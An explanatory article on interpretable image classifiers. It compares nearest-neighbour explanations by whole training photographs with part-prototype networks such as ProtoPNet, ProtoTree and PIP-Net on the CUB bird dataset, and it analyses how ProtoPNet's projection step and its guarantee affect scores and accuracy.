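# Whole training examples and learned part-prototypes as explanations of image classifiers

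## Explaining a classification by pointing to past examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, which turn the pixels into long lists of numbers and the numbers into a label. A person who sees only the label cannot tell what produced it. One family of methods explains the label by showing similar pictures from the training data, the labelled images from which the network learned. People explain or defend everyday judgements in much the same way, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of these methods.

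Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a small brown bird that resembles several others, one kind of classifier labels it and shows the five whole photographs of clay-coloured sparrows in its training data that are closest to the input. This display follows Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. Another kind marks the bird's head in the input and shows beside it the head of a clay-coloured sparrow cropped from a training photograph, then does the same with the wing. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the source of this second display and the sparrow example, and it introduced a classifier called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network).

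The explanation unit is the kind of evidence the user sees. In the five-photograph display, it is a whole case, meaning a complete, unaltered training example with its label. In the head-and-wing display, it is a part-prototype, a vector (a list of numbers) that the network learns during training to represent a small image region. The user sees the part-prototype as a patch of a training photograph.

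### Embeddings, patches and distance

Both kinds of classifier first convert the photograph into numbers. Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image network, which turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 = 49 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. Each cell lines up with a square of about 32 × 32 pixels, so one may fall on the sparrow's head and another on the twig under its feet. The list of numbers in one cell is called a latent patch. Averaging all 49 latent patches gives a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. Any such list, for an image or a region of one, is called an embedding.

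Training arranges the embeddings so that pictures from the same category tend to lie near each other. ProtoPNet measures nearness by the squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings z and p, ‖z − p‖² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + …, which is zero when the embeddings are identical. The classifier of Nguyen and colleagues uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two embeddings and ignores their overall size. A picture's nearest neighbour is the training picture closest to it, and a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier gives the input the most common label among its k nearest training pictures.

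Similarity measured by these numbers may not match the similarity a person sees. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model matched them by colour when it matched them by shape.

"Prototype" has several meanings in this literature. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) use it for a learned vector that lies very close to some training example. They note that in few-shot learning, where a system must learn a new category from a handful of pictures, a prototype is often the average of several embeddings and need not look like anything. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), distinguishes a prototype, which represents a whole object, from a part-prototype, which represents a piece of one.

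### The bird photographs

Most comparisons between the two kinds of classifier use the same dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, collected from Flickr and filtered by paid online workers. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes for features such as belly colour. The standard split has 5,994 photographs for training, about 30 per species, and 5,794 for testing.

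Birds are hard to classify because all species share the same parts, some pairs are difficult even for expert birdwatchers to tell apart, and two photographs of one species can differ widely in pose and lighting. But they are a fairly easy test for explanations by parts, since nearly every picture contains a head and a wing to match. Elhadri and colleagues list the scarcity of results outside such fine-grained recognition among the open problems of part-prototype models.

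In the original report, a system that had to find the bird in the full photograph before naming it got 10.3% right. The kNN classifier of Nguyen and colleagues reached 85.46% in 2022, against 85.83% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Almost all of that gain comes from the embedding. When they kept the kNN rule and the training photographs but took the embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million pictures of everyday things) instead of the nature photographs of iNaturalist, accuracy fell to 54.72%.

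Accuracies from different papers are not always comparable. Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the box around the bird, which removes much of the background. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test photographs.

### What the model compares and what the user sees

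The picture on the screen is never exactly what the model compared, though users can easily assume it is. The kNN classifier compares averages over 49 latent patches, while the user sees a photograph of a bird on a branch. ProtoPNet compares a single latent patch with a learned vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, while the user sees a rectangular crop. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a rectangle usually contains several features, and that the display doesn't show whether the match rests on colour, shape or texture.

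The number of examples shown can also mislead users. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the 20 nearest training photographs determine the label, but the user sees at most five, all from the predicted class. In one example, only two of the 20 belonged to the winning class. The user saw those two photographs, and only the stated confidence of 10% indicated that the other 18 had different labels.

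| On CUB | kNN classifier | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unit the model compares | Embedding of a whole photograph | Embedding of one grid cell |
| Unit the user sees | The whole photograph | A patch of a training photograph |
| Examples in store | 5,994 photographs | 2,000 part-prototypes, ten per species |
| Examples that enter the decision | The 20 nearest | All 2,000, through weighted scores |
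| Examples on the screen | Up to five | Ten or more |

### Deciding by examples and illustrating with them

Example photographs can also be shown with a label that was computed without them, in which case they are post-hoc neighbours. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a ResNet-34, which computes its label directly from the input. After it labelled an image, they searched only the training images of the predicted class for the three nearest to the input, and showed these to users.

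Removing enough of a kNN classifier's neighbours from its training set changes the label, but removing the post-hoc neighbours from the search doesn't change the ResNet-34's label, because the network assigns it before the search.

The difference is clearest when the label is wrong. The 2022 study includes a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, against a blue sky with clouds. The kNN classifier labelled it "parachute" because its neighbours were photographs of parachutes in cloudy blue skies, so a user who looked at them could see the cause of the mistake. If an ordinary network had made the same error, a search inside the predicted class could only have returned parachutes, and the user could not have told whether the sky had affected the label.

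Post-hoc neighbours still carry some information about the model. Poché and colleagues report that distances between raw inputs mostly describe the data, so many methods measure distance inside the network, as the 2021 study did. The neighbours then reflect what the network represents as similar, which is related to its decision but not the same thing. Li and colleagues objected more broadly to post-hoc explanation because it is easy to construct several convincing but conflicting accounts of one classification, none of which is the real reason for it.

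### Faithful and usable

An explanation is faithful if it shows what determined the model's output, and usable if it measurably helps people with a task, such as spotting the model's errors. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from anything that depends on how people respond. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to image classifiers.

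They illustrate this with an invented text classifier that highlights the words that supposedly mattered. When its answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. The highlights are therefore usable but not faithful, since they are chosen at random. Conversely, for the sparrow, a printout of the 2,048 numbers for the input and for each of its 20 neighbours would be faithful but no help to a birdwatcher.

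Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure one aspect of it, which they call consistency. The consistency at an input x is the share of inputs with the same explanation as x that also receive the same prediction. If "contains a zebra" is the explanation for labelling one landscape "savannah", any other landscape with that explanation should get the same label. The share depends on which inputs occur in practice, so an explanation system can score well on one population of pictures and badly on another.

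A model that decides by comparing the input with examples is more likely to give faithful explanations, and many researchers call such models interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg treat that phrase as a claim that needs proof. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) justifies their caution. It shows that several inputs can share the same prototype explanation and still receive different predictions, so the explanations can be inconsistent even when the prototypes take part in the decision.

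### From nearest neighbours to ProtoPNet

Classifying by the nearest known example is one of the oldest ideas in pattern recognition. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the nearest-neighbour method in 1951, and Cover and Hart gave it a theoretical basis in 1967 by proving a bound on its error rate. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the bound for two categories. If R* is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, the error rate of the single-nearest-neighbour rule ends up between R* and 2R*(1 − R*) as the number of training examples grows without limit, provided the probability of each category varies smoothly across inputs. For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong at most 9.5% of the time in that limit.

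The guarantee relies on unlimited training data, which would put the nearest neighbour very close to the input, and thirty photographs per species is far short of that. Poché and colleagues note that when training data are sparse, the nearest case may be far from the input, which makes its relevance as an explanation doubtful.

A second origin of explanation by example is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose new patient's symptoms bring to mind a patient from two weeks earlier, and who reuses the earlier diagnosis. They trace the field to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory. They also cite Wittgenstein's observation that natural concepts such as "bird" are hard to define by a list of necessary features, which suggests defining a concept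 by its instances instead. By their standards, an image classifier is a limited case-based reasoner. A typical case in their sense has rich internal structure, and the system adapts the old solution to the new problem, whereas a kNN classifier copies a label.

Li and colleagues built this idea into a neural network. Their classifier learns a small set of prototypes, each standing for a whole image, and labels an input using its distances to them. For handwritten digits they used 15 prototypes, each an embedding of 40 numbers. To make the prototypes readable, they trained a decoder alongside the classifier, a second network that turns embeddings back into pictures. Two extra terms in the training objective kept the pictures sensible by pulling every prototype towards some training example and every training example towards some prototype. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly,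 compared with 99.23% for a conventional network of similar complexity.

The decoded images can misrepresent the prototypes. One of the 15 looks like a 2, but its strongest learned weights connect it to 7 and 8. Prototypes for a clothing dataset lost stripes and collars. The problem was worse on photographs of natural scenes, where Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic images. Narayanan and Bergen (2024) also note, in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, that nothing guarantees a decoded prototype corresponds to anything plausible.

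ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, changed the earlier model in two ways. First, each prototype represents a single cell of the 7 × 7 grid instead of a whole image, so a head can match a head even if the rest of the bird looks different. Second, ProtoPNet replaces the decoder with projection, a training step that swaps each learned prototype for the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species. The corresponding part of that photograph can then be shown as a picture of the prototype. Most later part-prototype models build on this design.

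In a part-prototype network, projection replaces each learned vector with a different one, and the difference between the two, called the projection gap, can change scores and accuracy. A kNN classifier, which explains by whole training examples, has no learned vector to replace. A whole photograph includes the sky and the branch as evidence along with the bird, while a part-prototype leaves the user to work out what the part has in common with its match. The kNN classifier stores every training photograph and the part-prototype network stores ten vectors per species, though either number can be reduced, with some drawbacks. Measuring how faithful and how useful the explanations are takes separate experiments, on the model and on people respectively.

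## How each kind of classifier reaches its decision

Suppose both classifiers receive the same photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow on a twig. Each passes it through a backbone, the part of a neural network that turns pixels into embeddings, which has usually been pretrained on other images. The classifiers differ in how they use the resulting 49 latent patches. The kNN classifier merges them into one embedding and takes a vote among the labels of the nearest training photographs, while ProtoPNet keeps them separate and scores them against its part-prototypes.

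### Whole cases: average, rank and vote

If z₁ to z₄₉ are the latent patches, the embedding of the photograph is their average:

f = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₄₉) / 49

Averaging discards the location of everything in the picture and gives the cell with the twig the same weight as the cell with the bird's head.

The classifier then computes the cosine distance from f to the embedding g of every training photograph:

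D(f, g) = 1 − (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

Here f · g means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and ‖f‖ is the length of f, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of zero because they point in the same direction, although one is twice as long as the other. On CUB the classifier computes 5,994 of these distances and sorts them to rank the whole training set from most to least similar.

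Only the 20 top-ranked photographs vote, with one vote each. Suppose nine show clay-coloured sparrows, seven show Brewer's sparrows and four show chipping sparrows. The classifier chooses clay-coloured sparrow because it picks the most common label, even if that label has no majority. The confidence score is the winner's share of the votes, here 9/20 or 45%. It moves in steps of five percentage points and isn't an estimate of the probability that the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues displayed it as a percentage to match the format of an ordinary ResNet-50's confidence score.

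All 20 photographs count equally in the vote, whatever their rank. The seven Brewer's sparrows could be the seven nearest photographs and still lose to nine clay-coloured sparrows further down the list. With k = 10, Brewer's sparrow would then win with seven votes out of ten, so the label would depend on k. Nguyen and colleagues tried k = 10, 20, 50 and 100, and kept 20 because it gave the best accuracy. Much larger values suit CUB badly because each species has only about 30 training photographs. With k = 50, at least 20 or so votes must go to other species, however good the embedding is.

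The kNN classifier has no training stage of its own. Once the backbone exists, everything specific to the 200 bird species is in the stored photographs and their labels. To add another species, a developer would compute embeddings for some photographs of it and add them to the list.

### Part-prototypes: distance, score and sum

ProtoPNet adds two small layers after the backbone. They transform each latent patch separately, giving it the same length as a prototype and values between 0 and 1. The model then computes the squared distance between each of its 2,000 prototypes (ten per species) and each of a photograph's 49 latent patches, which gives 98,000 distances per photograph.

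The network reduces these to one score per prototype. For a prototype p, the score is

score(p) = the maximum, over all latent patches z, of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d² = ‖z − p‖²

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score falls as the distance grows, so the maximum always comes from the latent patch closest to the prototype. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

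| Squared distance d² | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

A part that is missing from the photograph adds almost nothing, while one nearly exact match can outweigh two loose ones.

Solving the formula for the squared distance gives d² = (1 − εeˢ) / (eˢ − 1), where s is the score. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of the network, the sparrow's head scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The corresponding squared distances are about 0.019 and 0.31. The scores differ by a factor of less than three, but the squared distances differ by a factor of about 16. Since the user sees scores, the gap between a close match and a loose one looks much smaller than it was in the embedding.

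The last layer holds 400,000 weights, one for every pair of a prototype and a species. For each species, the network multiplies each of the 2,000 prototype scores by its weight for that species and adds the results. It then picks the species with the highest total. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. The network multiplies both scores by their weights and includes them in the red-bellied woodpecker's total.

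Finally, the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by their sum. If the two sparrow heads were the only prototypes, and each counted only towards its own species with a weight of 1, the totals would be 3.954 and 1.447, and the softmax would give clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 92%.

Taking the maximum lets a wing prototype match a wing anywhere in the picture, which helps with birds in different poses. It also lets two prototypes match the same cell, and a head prototype can have its best match on a foot. Each prototype contributes one number no matter how many cells resemble it, so two visible wings count no more than one.

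### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Each training photograph is labeled with its species but not its parts, so ProtoPNet has to find useful parts from the species labels alone. Chen and colleagues train it in three stages.

The first stage adjusts the backbone, the two added layers and the prototypes together, in many small steps that lower a combined loss:

loss = CrsEnt + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

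CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species, averaged over the training photographs. A probability of 92% costs about 0.08, and a probability of 10% costs 2.3. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms count. For n training photographs, these are

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over latent patches z of photograph i and prototypes p of its own species

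Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over latent patches z of photograph i and prototypes p of all other species

Lowering the cluster cost, Clst, pulls some latent patch of each photograph towards some prototype of the correct species. Because the separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, lowering it pushes each photograph's latent patches away from the nearest prototype of any wrong species. If the two head prototypes were the nearest correct-species and wrong-species prototypes to the sparrow photograph, the photograph would contribute 0.019 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost.

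The cluster cost uses a minimum, so it is low whenever one latent patch is close to one of the ten prototypes. The patch need not show the bird, and the other nine prototypes need not be close to any patch or differ from one another. Some prototypes do end up matching the background. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so an automatic check can remove it.

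During this first stage, the weights of the last layer stay fixed at values that Chen and colleagues set by hand, which are 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Counting only the two sparrow heads, the total for clay-coloured sparrow would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the total for Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. Resemblance to a wrong species' prototype therefore raises the wrong total and lowers the right one. Because the weights can't change, the network can reduce this effect only by moving the embeddings and prototypes.

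The separation cost and the negative weights also discourage prototypes for features that several species share. If two warbler species have yellow breasts, a yellow-breast prototype for one will match photographs of the other and raise the loss.

The second stage, projection, ties each prototype to a real training patch. The third stage changes only the last layer. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the sum of |w| over all weights w between a prototype and a species other than its own. The penalty drives these weights, which started at −0.5, towards zero. Chen and colleagues add it to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird gets one label because it lacks the parts of another species. Because only the last layer changes, the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Training can repeat the three stages several times.

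### Trees, shared pools and presence scores

According to Elhadri and colleagues, giving each species a fixed ten prototypes produces many duplicates, because some parts distinguish groups of species rather than single species. Several later designs still match parts but change how the model stores the prototypes or combines the matches.

ProtoTree (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*) replaces the weighted sum with a binary decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and d is the distance from that prototype to the nearest latent patch. A share e⁻ᵈ of the photograph's weight goes right, towards "present", and the rest goes left, towards "absent". An exact match sends everything right, and at d = 0.69 the split is even. During training the photograph takes every path at once, and the weight that reaches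 a leaf is the product of the shares along the way, for example 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. Each leaf holds a learned probability for every species, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities across the leaves, weighted by the weight that reaches each leaf. After training, the model can keep only the path to the leaf with the most weight, which gave the same label as the full calculation for 99.9% of test photographs. On CUB a path had about eight branching points on average and never more than nine. For a scarlet tanager, the path might record a red chest and a black wing as present and a black stripe near the eye as absent.

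In ProtoTree, the absence of a part counts as evidence. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object that a bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings may be a sparrow, but many other birds also fit that description. Their model, ProtoPool, keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum and lets species share prototypes. On CUB, each species has up to ten slots, filled from one pool of 202 prototypes. Training determines which prototype fills each slot. At first, every prototype has a probability of about 0.005 of filling a given slot. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise and gradually sharpens the probabilities until one prototype has nearly all the probability for the slot. A further loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of one species. In the trained model, the prothonotary warbler and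 Wilson's warbler share four prototypes related to yellow feathers and have separate ones for their heads and wings.

ProtoPool also changes the score to keep prototypes off the background. It takes the highest similarity between the prototype and any latent patch, as ProtoPNet does, and subtracts the average similarity over all the latent patches. A prototype of blue sky resembles many patches about equally, so its highest and average similarities are close and its score is low. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype of striped wings has a highest similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so its score is 5.58. The last layer's weights start at 1 for a species' own slots and 0 for all others, which removes ProtoPNet's negative starting weights.

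*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, uses each position in the latent patch's list of numbers as a prototype instead of storing separate prototype vectors. This gives 768 prototypes with one of its backbones and 2,048 with the other. In each cell, a softmax makes the numbers add up to 1, so they act as probabilities that the cell shows each prototype, ideally 1 for a single prototype and 0 for the rest. A prototype's presence score is its highest value over all cells. The total for a species is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative. If hardly any relevant prototype is present, all totals stay near zero and PIP-Net can leave the image unlabelled. By contrast, ProtoPNet's probabilities always add up to 1, so some species ranks highest even for a picture of a car. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of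 Prototype Neural Networks*, describe PIP-Net's prototypes as indirect, because the model takes the similarity maps directly from the backbone's output without comparing it to stored vectors.

PIP-Net starts learning its prototypes before it uses the species labels, because training on labels alone can produce prototypes with mixed meanings. The paper gives the example of a class whose pictures contain either a sun or a dog. A model trained only on the class labels can learn one prototype for both, which a user would have trouble interpreting. In the preliminary stage, the network receives two altered versions of each photograph, and one loss term rewards it for giving corresponding patches the same prototype. The network could satisfy that term by assigning every patch of every picture to a single prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch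 of images.

Several designs from 2026 freeze the backbone and train only what comes after it. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) takes a trained classifier and learns a codebook, a list of prototypes that belong to no particular class. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has about ten times as many prototypes as there are classes. Each latent patch is assigned to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, and training moves that prototype towards its assigned patches. The patches stay fixed, whereas ProtoPNet's first stage moves patches and prototypes towards each other. Class labels are used only afterwards, when a new last layer learns non-negative weights from presence scores, as in PIP-Net.

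*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the backbone and learns a shared bank of 1,024 prototypes without any labels. For each picture, the model selects 16 prototypes and assigns every position to exactly one of them. A wheel prototype has to cover many sorts of wheel, so the model also stores a short code for how the wheel in the picture differs from the prototype. A small second network then uses the prototypes, their positions and the codes to reconstruct the backbone's summary of the whole picture, and a classifier can compute the label from this reconstruction. Everything that reaches the label passes through the prototypes and codes, but the second network mixes them, so a user can't add up their contributions one by one as with ProtoPNet.

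A design called AMP keeps separate prototypes for each species and changes what a prototype is. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that late in training the cross-entropy loss squeezes the embeddings of one species towards a single point. The prototypes follow, and the explanation then shows much the same region several times. AMP gives each species ten directions at right angles to one another, and it enforces the right angles at every training step, so two directions can't merge. The total for a species is

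total = Σₖ σₖ · max (uₖ · z)², with the maximum over all latent patches z

where uₖ is a direction and σₖ its weight. Every training update subtracts a small constant from each weight and stops at zero, and a direction with a weight of zero drops out. Most bird species end up with three active directions.

For the display, AMP looks up the training patch with the highest value of (uₖ · z)² among photographs of the predicted species, but it doesn't use this patch to make the decision. The display can also be misleading, because squaring gives a latent patch that points exactly opposite to uₖ the same value as one that points along it. In principle, the display could therefore match an input patch with a training patch even though their dot products with uₖ have opposite signs.

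Other recent work changes the size of a prototype or when labels are used. In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026), each prototype is an unordered set of vectors, so one prototype can cover a long curved horn that spans several patches. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) learn a bank of prototypes from unlabelled heart recordings and audio, so the same bank can serve several tasks. For a new task, they assign the prototypes to its labels in a separate calculation, then project them onto real examples.

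### What the user sees and what stays off the screen

In the vote of nine, seven and four, the user of the kNN classifier would see the input, the label "clay-coloured sparrow", a confidence of 45% and the five highest-ranked photographs with that label, which need not be the five nearest overall. The screen leaves out the other four clay-coloured sparrows, all eleven neighbours of other species, and the distances. Without the distances, five photographs that are very close to the input and five that are only closer than the rest can look like equally strong evidence.

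The percentage doesn't show the user whether another species came close to winning. The winner gets 45% with nine votes against seven and four, where the second species is close, and also with nine votes against eleven species with one vote each.

The ProtoPNet display shows more of the arithmetic. For each prototype of a species, it gives the training photograph the prototype came from, the matching region in the input, a heat map, the score, the weight and their product. Both the region and the prototype's own picture come from the 7 × 7 map of scores. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, keeps the pixels in the top 5% and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle covers at least that area, more than twice the area of the 32 × 32 pixels that line up with one cell of the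 map. The rectangle is larger if the top pixels are scattered.

The ten rows for the predicted species leave out the other 1,990 terms of the sum. The third training stage pushes their weights towards zero, but many tiny terms can add up. If each of these weights were −0.001 and the average score were 1, together they would lower the total by 1.99, about as much as a loose match adds. The rows for one species also don't show how close the runner-up came. A total of 25 corresponds to a probability of about 73% if the runner-up has 24 and all other species are far lower, but nearly 100% if the runner-up has 15. To find this out, the user also has to look at the runner-up's rows.

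ProtoTree's explanation leaves out the least of the calculation once the model has reduced its tree to a single path. After the backbone, the calculation then consists only of the comparisons along that path, at most nine on CUB, and the probabilities in the final leaf. For PIP-Net, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues include a prototype in the explanation of a photograph only if its presence score is above 0.1. With the better of their two backbones, this gives about ten prototypes per bird photograph, of which about four count towards the predicted species. Presence scores below 0.1 still enter the totals, so the displayed sum can be slightly lower than the actual total.

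All of these displays show only the steps after the backbone. A user can see that two heads matched, or that five photographs were near the input, but not which features of the pixels led the backbone to place them close together.

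## What projection changes, and why whole cases do not need it

ProtoPNet needs projection because no photograph produced the numbers in a freely learned prototype, so no picture of it would be honest. Chen and colleagues define projection for a prototype p of species k as

p ← the z in Z with the smallest ‖z − p‖

where Z holds every latent patch of every training photograph of species k. With about 30 photographs per species and 49 patches in each, p has roughly 1,470 candidates. After projection, the prototype's numbers are those of one cell in one photograph. (Drawing that cell as a region of pixels adds an error of its own.)

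In *ProtoEEGNet*, a ProtoPNet for recordings of brain activity, Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023) give a second reason for projecting, which is that it keeps prototypes from drifting into parts of the embedding space where there are no training data. However, projection changes the learned vectors, which can raise the cross-entropy and so lower accuracy (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*).

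### How a small move changes a score

Suppose a patch of the input lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from the learned prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head, which gives it a score of 3.93. If projection moves the prototype to a squared distance of 0.04 from the patch, the score falls to 3.26. The unsquared distances are 0.141 and 0.200, so the prototype only has to move 0.059 directly away from the patch to cause this drop.

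The same move changes the score of a loose match much less. At a squared distance of 1, it lowers the score only from 0.69 to 0.64. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so projection changes the scores of the best matches most, and those scores contribute most to the total.

With a weight of 1, a fall of 0.67 in one prototype's score nearly halves the softmax odds of the species against any other species. If the scores of all ten of the species' prototypes fell that much, the odds would shrink by a factor of about 800.

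Projection can also raise a score by moving the prototype closer to the input patch. The score rises most for the photograph that supplied the new vector, because one of its cells now matches the prototype exactly and scores 9.21, the highest value the formula allows when ε = 0.0001.

### ProtoPNet's guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove a result, Theorem 2.1, about when projection cannot change a correct label. Let b be a prototype before projection, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the patch of the input closest to b. The theorem needs one number δ between 0 and 1 for which all of the following hold:

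- z is still the input's closest patch to the prototype after projection.
- For every prototype of the correct species, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1) ‖z − b‖, and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- For every prototype of every other species, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m′, and the last layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.

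Projection then lowers the correct species' total by at most

Δmax = m′ · log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and raises any other total by at most the same amount. If the top two totals are at least 2Δmax apart, the label stays the same.

With ten prototypes per species, the guarantee requires a lead of at least 13.9, however little the prototypes move. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) equals 2 + δ − δ², which lies between 2 and 2.25 for every permitted δ, so Δmax lies between 6.9 and 8.1. At a lead of 13.9, the softmax gives the winner about a million times the probability of the runner-up. Chen and colleagues understate this requirement when they describe the theorem as covering examples that the model classified correctly "with some confidence".

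A lead of 13.9 is possible. Over ten prototypes, it averages 1.39 per prototype, and the two sparrow heads in Chen and colleagues' diagram differ by 2.5. But the lead can easily be smaller if a photograph shows only some of the species' parts well, or if the species has a close lookalike. For comparison, *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) shows a network classifying a Laysan albatross with a total of 15.89, against 5.11 for a western gull. The theorem doesn't apply to that network, which computes its totals differently, but its lead of 10.8 already corresponds to odds of about 48,000 to one.

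The 13.9 comes from a loose bound, however. Write d for the distance between z and the prototype before projection and d′ for the distance afterwards. The fall in one score of the correct species is

log((d² + 1) / (d′² + 1)) + log((d′² + ε) / (d² + ε))

The conditions make d′² at most (1+δ)d², so the second logarithm is at most log(1+δ). The first is at most log(2−δ), and adding the two limits gives the theorem's bound. But the first logarithm can reach its limit only if d′ is zero, and then projection has moved the prototype exactly onto the input patch and raised the score. The worst case is the largest d′ the conditions allow, where the first logarithm is negative, so a score of the correct species can fall by no more than log(1+δ). By a similar argument, a score of another species can rise by no more than −2 log(1−θ).

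With δ = 0.1, these limits add up to about 1 for the ten prototypes of the correct species and about 1 for those of a rival. A lead of about 2 is therefore enough to ensure that projection doesn't change the prediction, whereas the published formula requires 14.7.

The conditions on movement are harder to meet. With δ = 0.1, no prototype of the correct species may move by more than 4.9% of its distance from the input patch. Larger values of δ allow larger moves but require the input patch to be closer to the prototype. For any δ, no prototype of the correct species may move by more than about 0.17. Each of the species' ten prototypes must also lie within a distance of 1 of some patch in the photograph, so a branch hiding the bird's wing can break the condition.

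Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the moves small, but for each photograph, that term acts on only one of the species' ten prototypes. When Peng and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on CUB without projection, its prototypes lay on average 1.36 from the nearest training patch, about eight times the largest move that the theorem allows. Projection might still have left the labels unchanged, but the theorem could not have guaranteed it.

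The weights of zero look like another mismatch, since ProtoPNet's last layer starts with −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. At the first projection, this turns out to be harmless. Let S be the sum of a species' own ten scores and T the sum of all 2,000. The total for the species is

S − 0.5(T − S) = 1.5S − 0.5T

The term 0.5T is the same for every species, so the difference between two species' scores is 1.5 times the difference between their values of S, and the ranking is the same as with weights of zero. The mismatch starts to matter when training repeats its three stages, because by then the last layer has learned a different weight for each prototype.

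### Accuracy with and without projection

Few papers report accuracy both with and without projection. The two with the clearest figures use CUB and Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models. Nauta and colleagues measured ProtoTree's accuracy before and after replacing its prototypes. Peng and colleagues compared training with and without projection, for ProtoPNet and for their own network, ProtoSolo. The distances in the table are measured from each learned prototype to the nearest item in the training set that could replace it.

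| Model and dataset | Average distance | Accuracy without projection | Accuracy with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, CUB | 0.0020 | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| ProtoTree, Cars | 0.0005 | 86.58% | 86.58% |
| ProtoSolo, CUB | 0.01 | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| ProtoSolo, Cars | 0.01 | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 1.36 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPNet, Cars | 1.16 | 89.9% | 86.1% |

ProtoTree's figures give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same trained networks before and after the replacement, averaged over five runs. Accuracy didn't change because the prototypes hardly moved. ProtoTree gives full weight to "present" only for an exact match, so training pushes the prototypes onto patches. Its prototypes also don't belong to any species, so each can take the nearest patch from any of the 5,994 training photographs, about 200 times as many candidates as a ProtoPNet prototype has.

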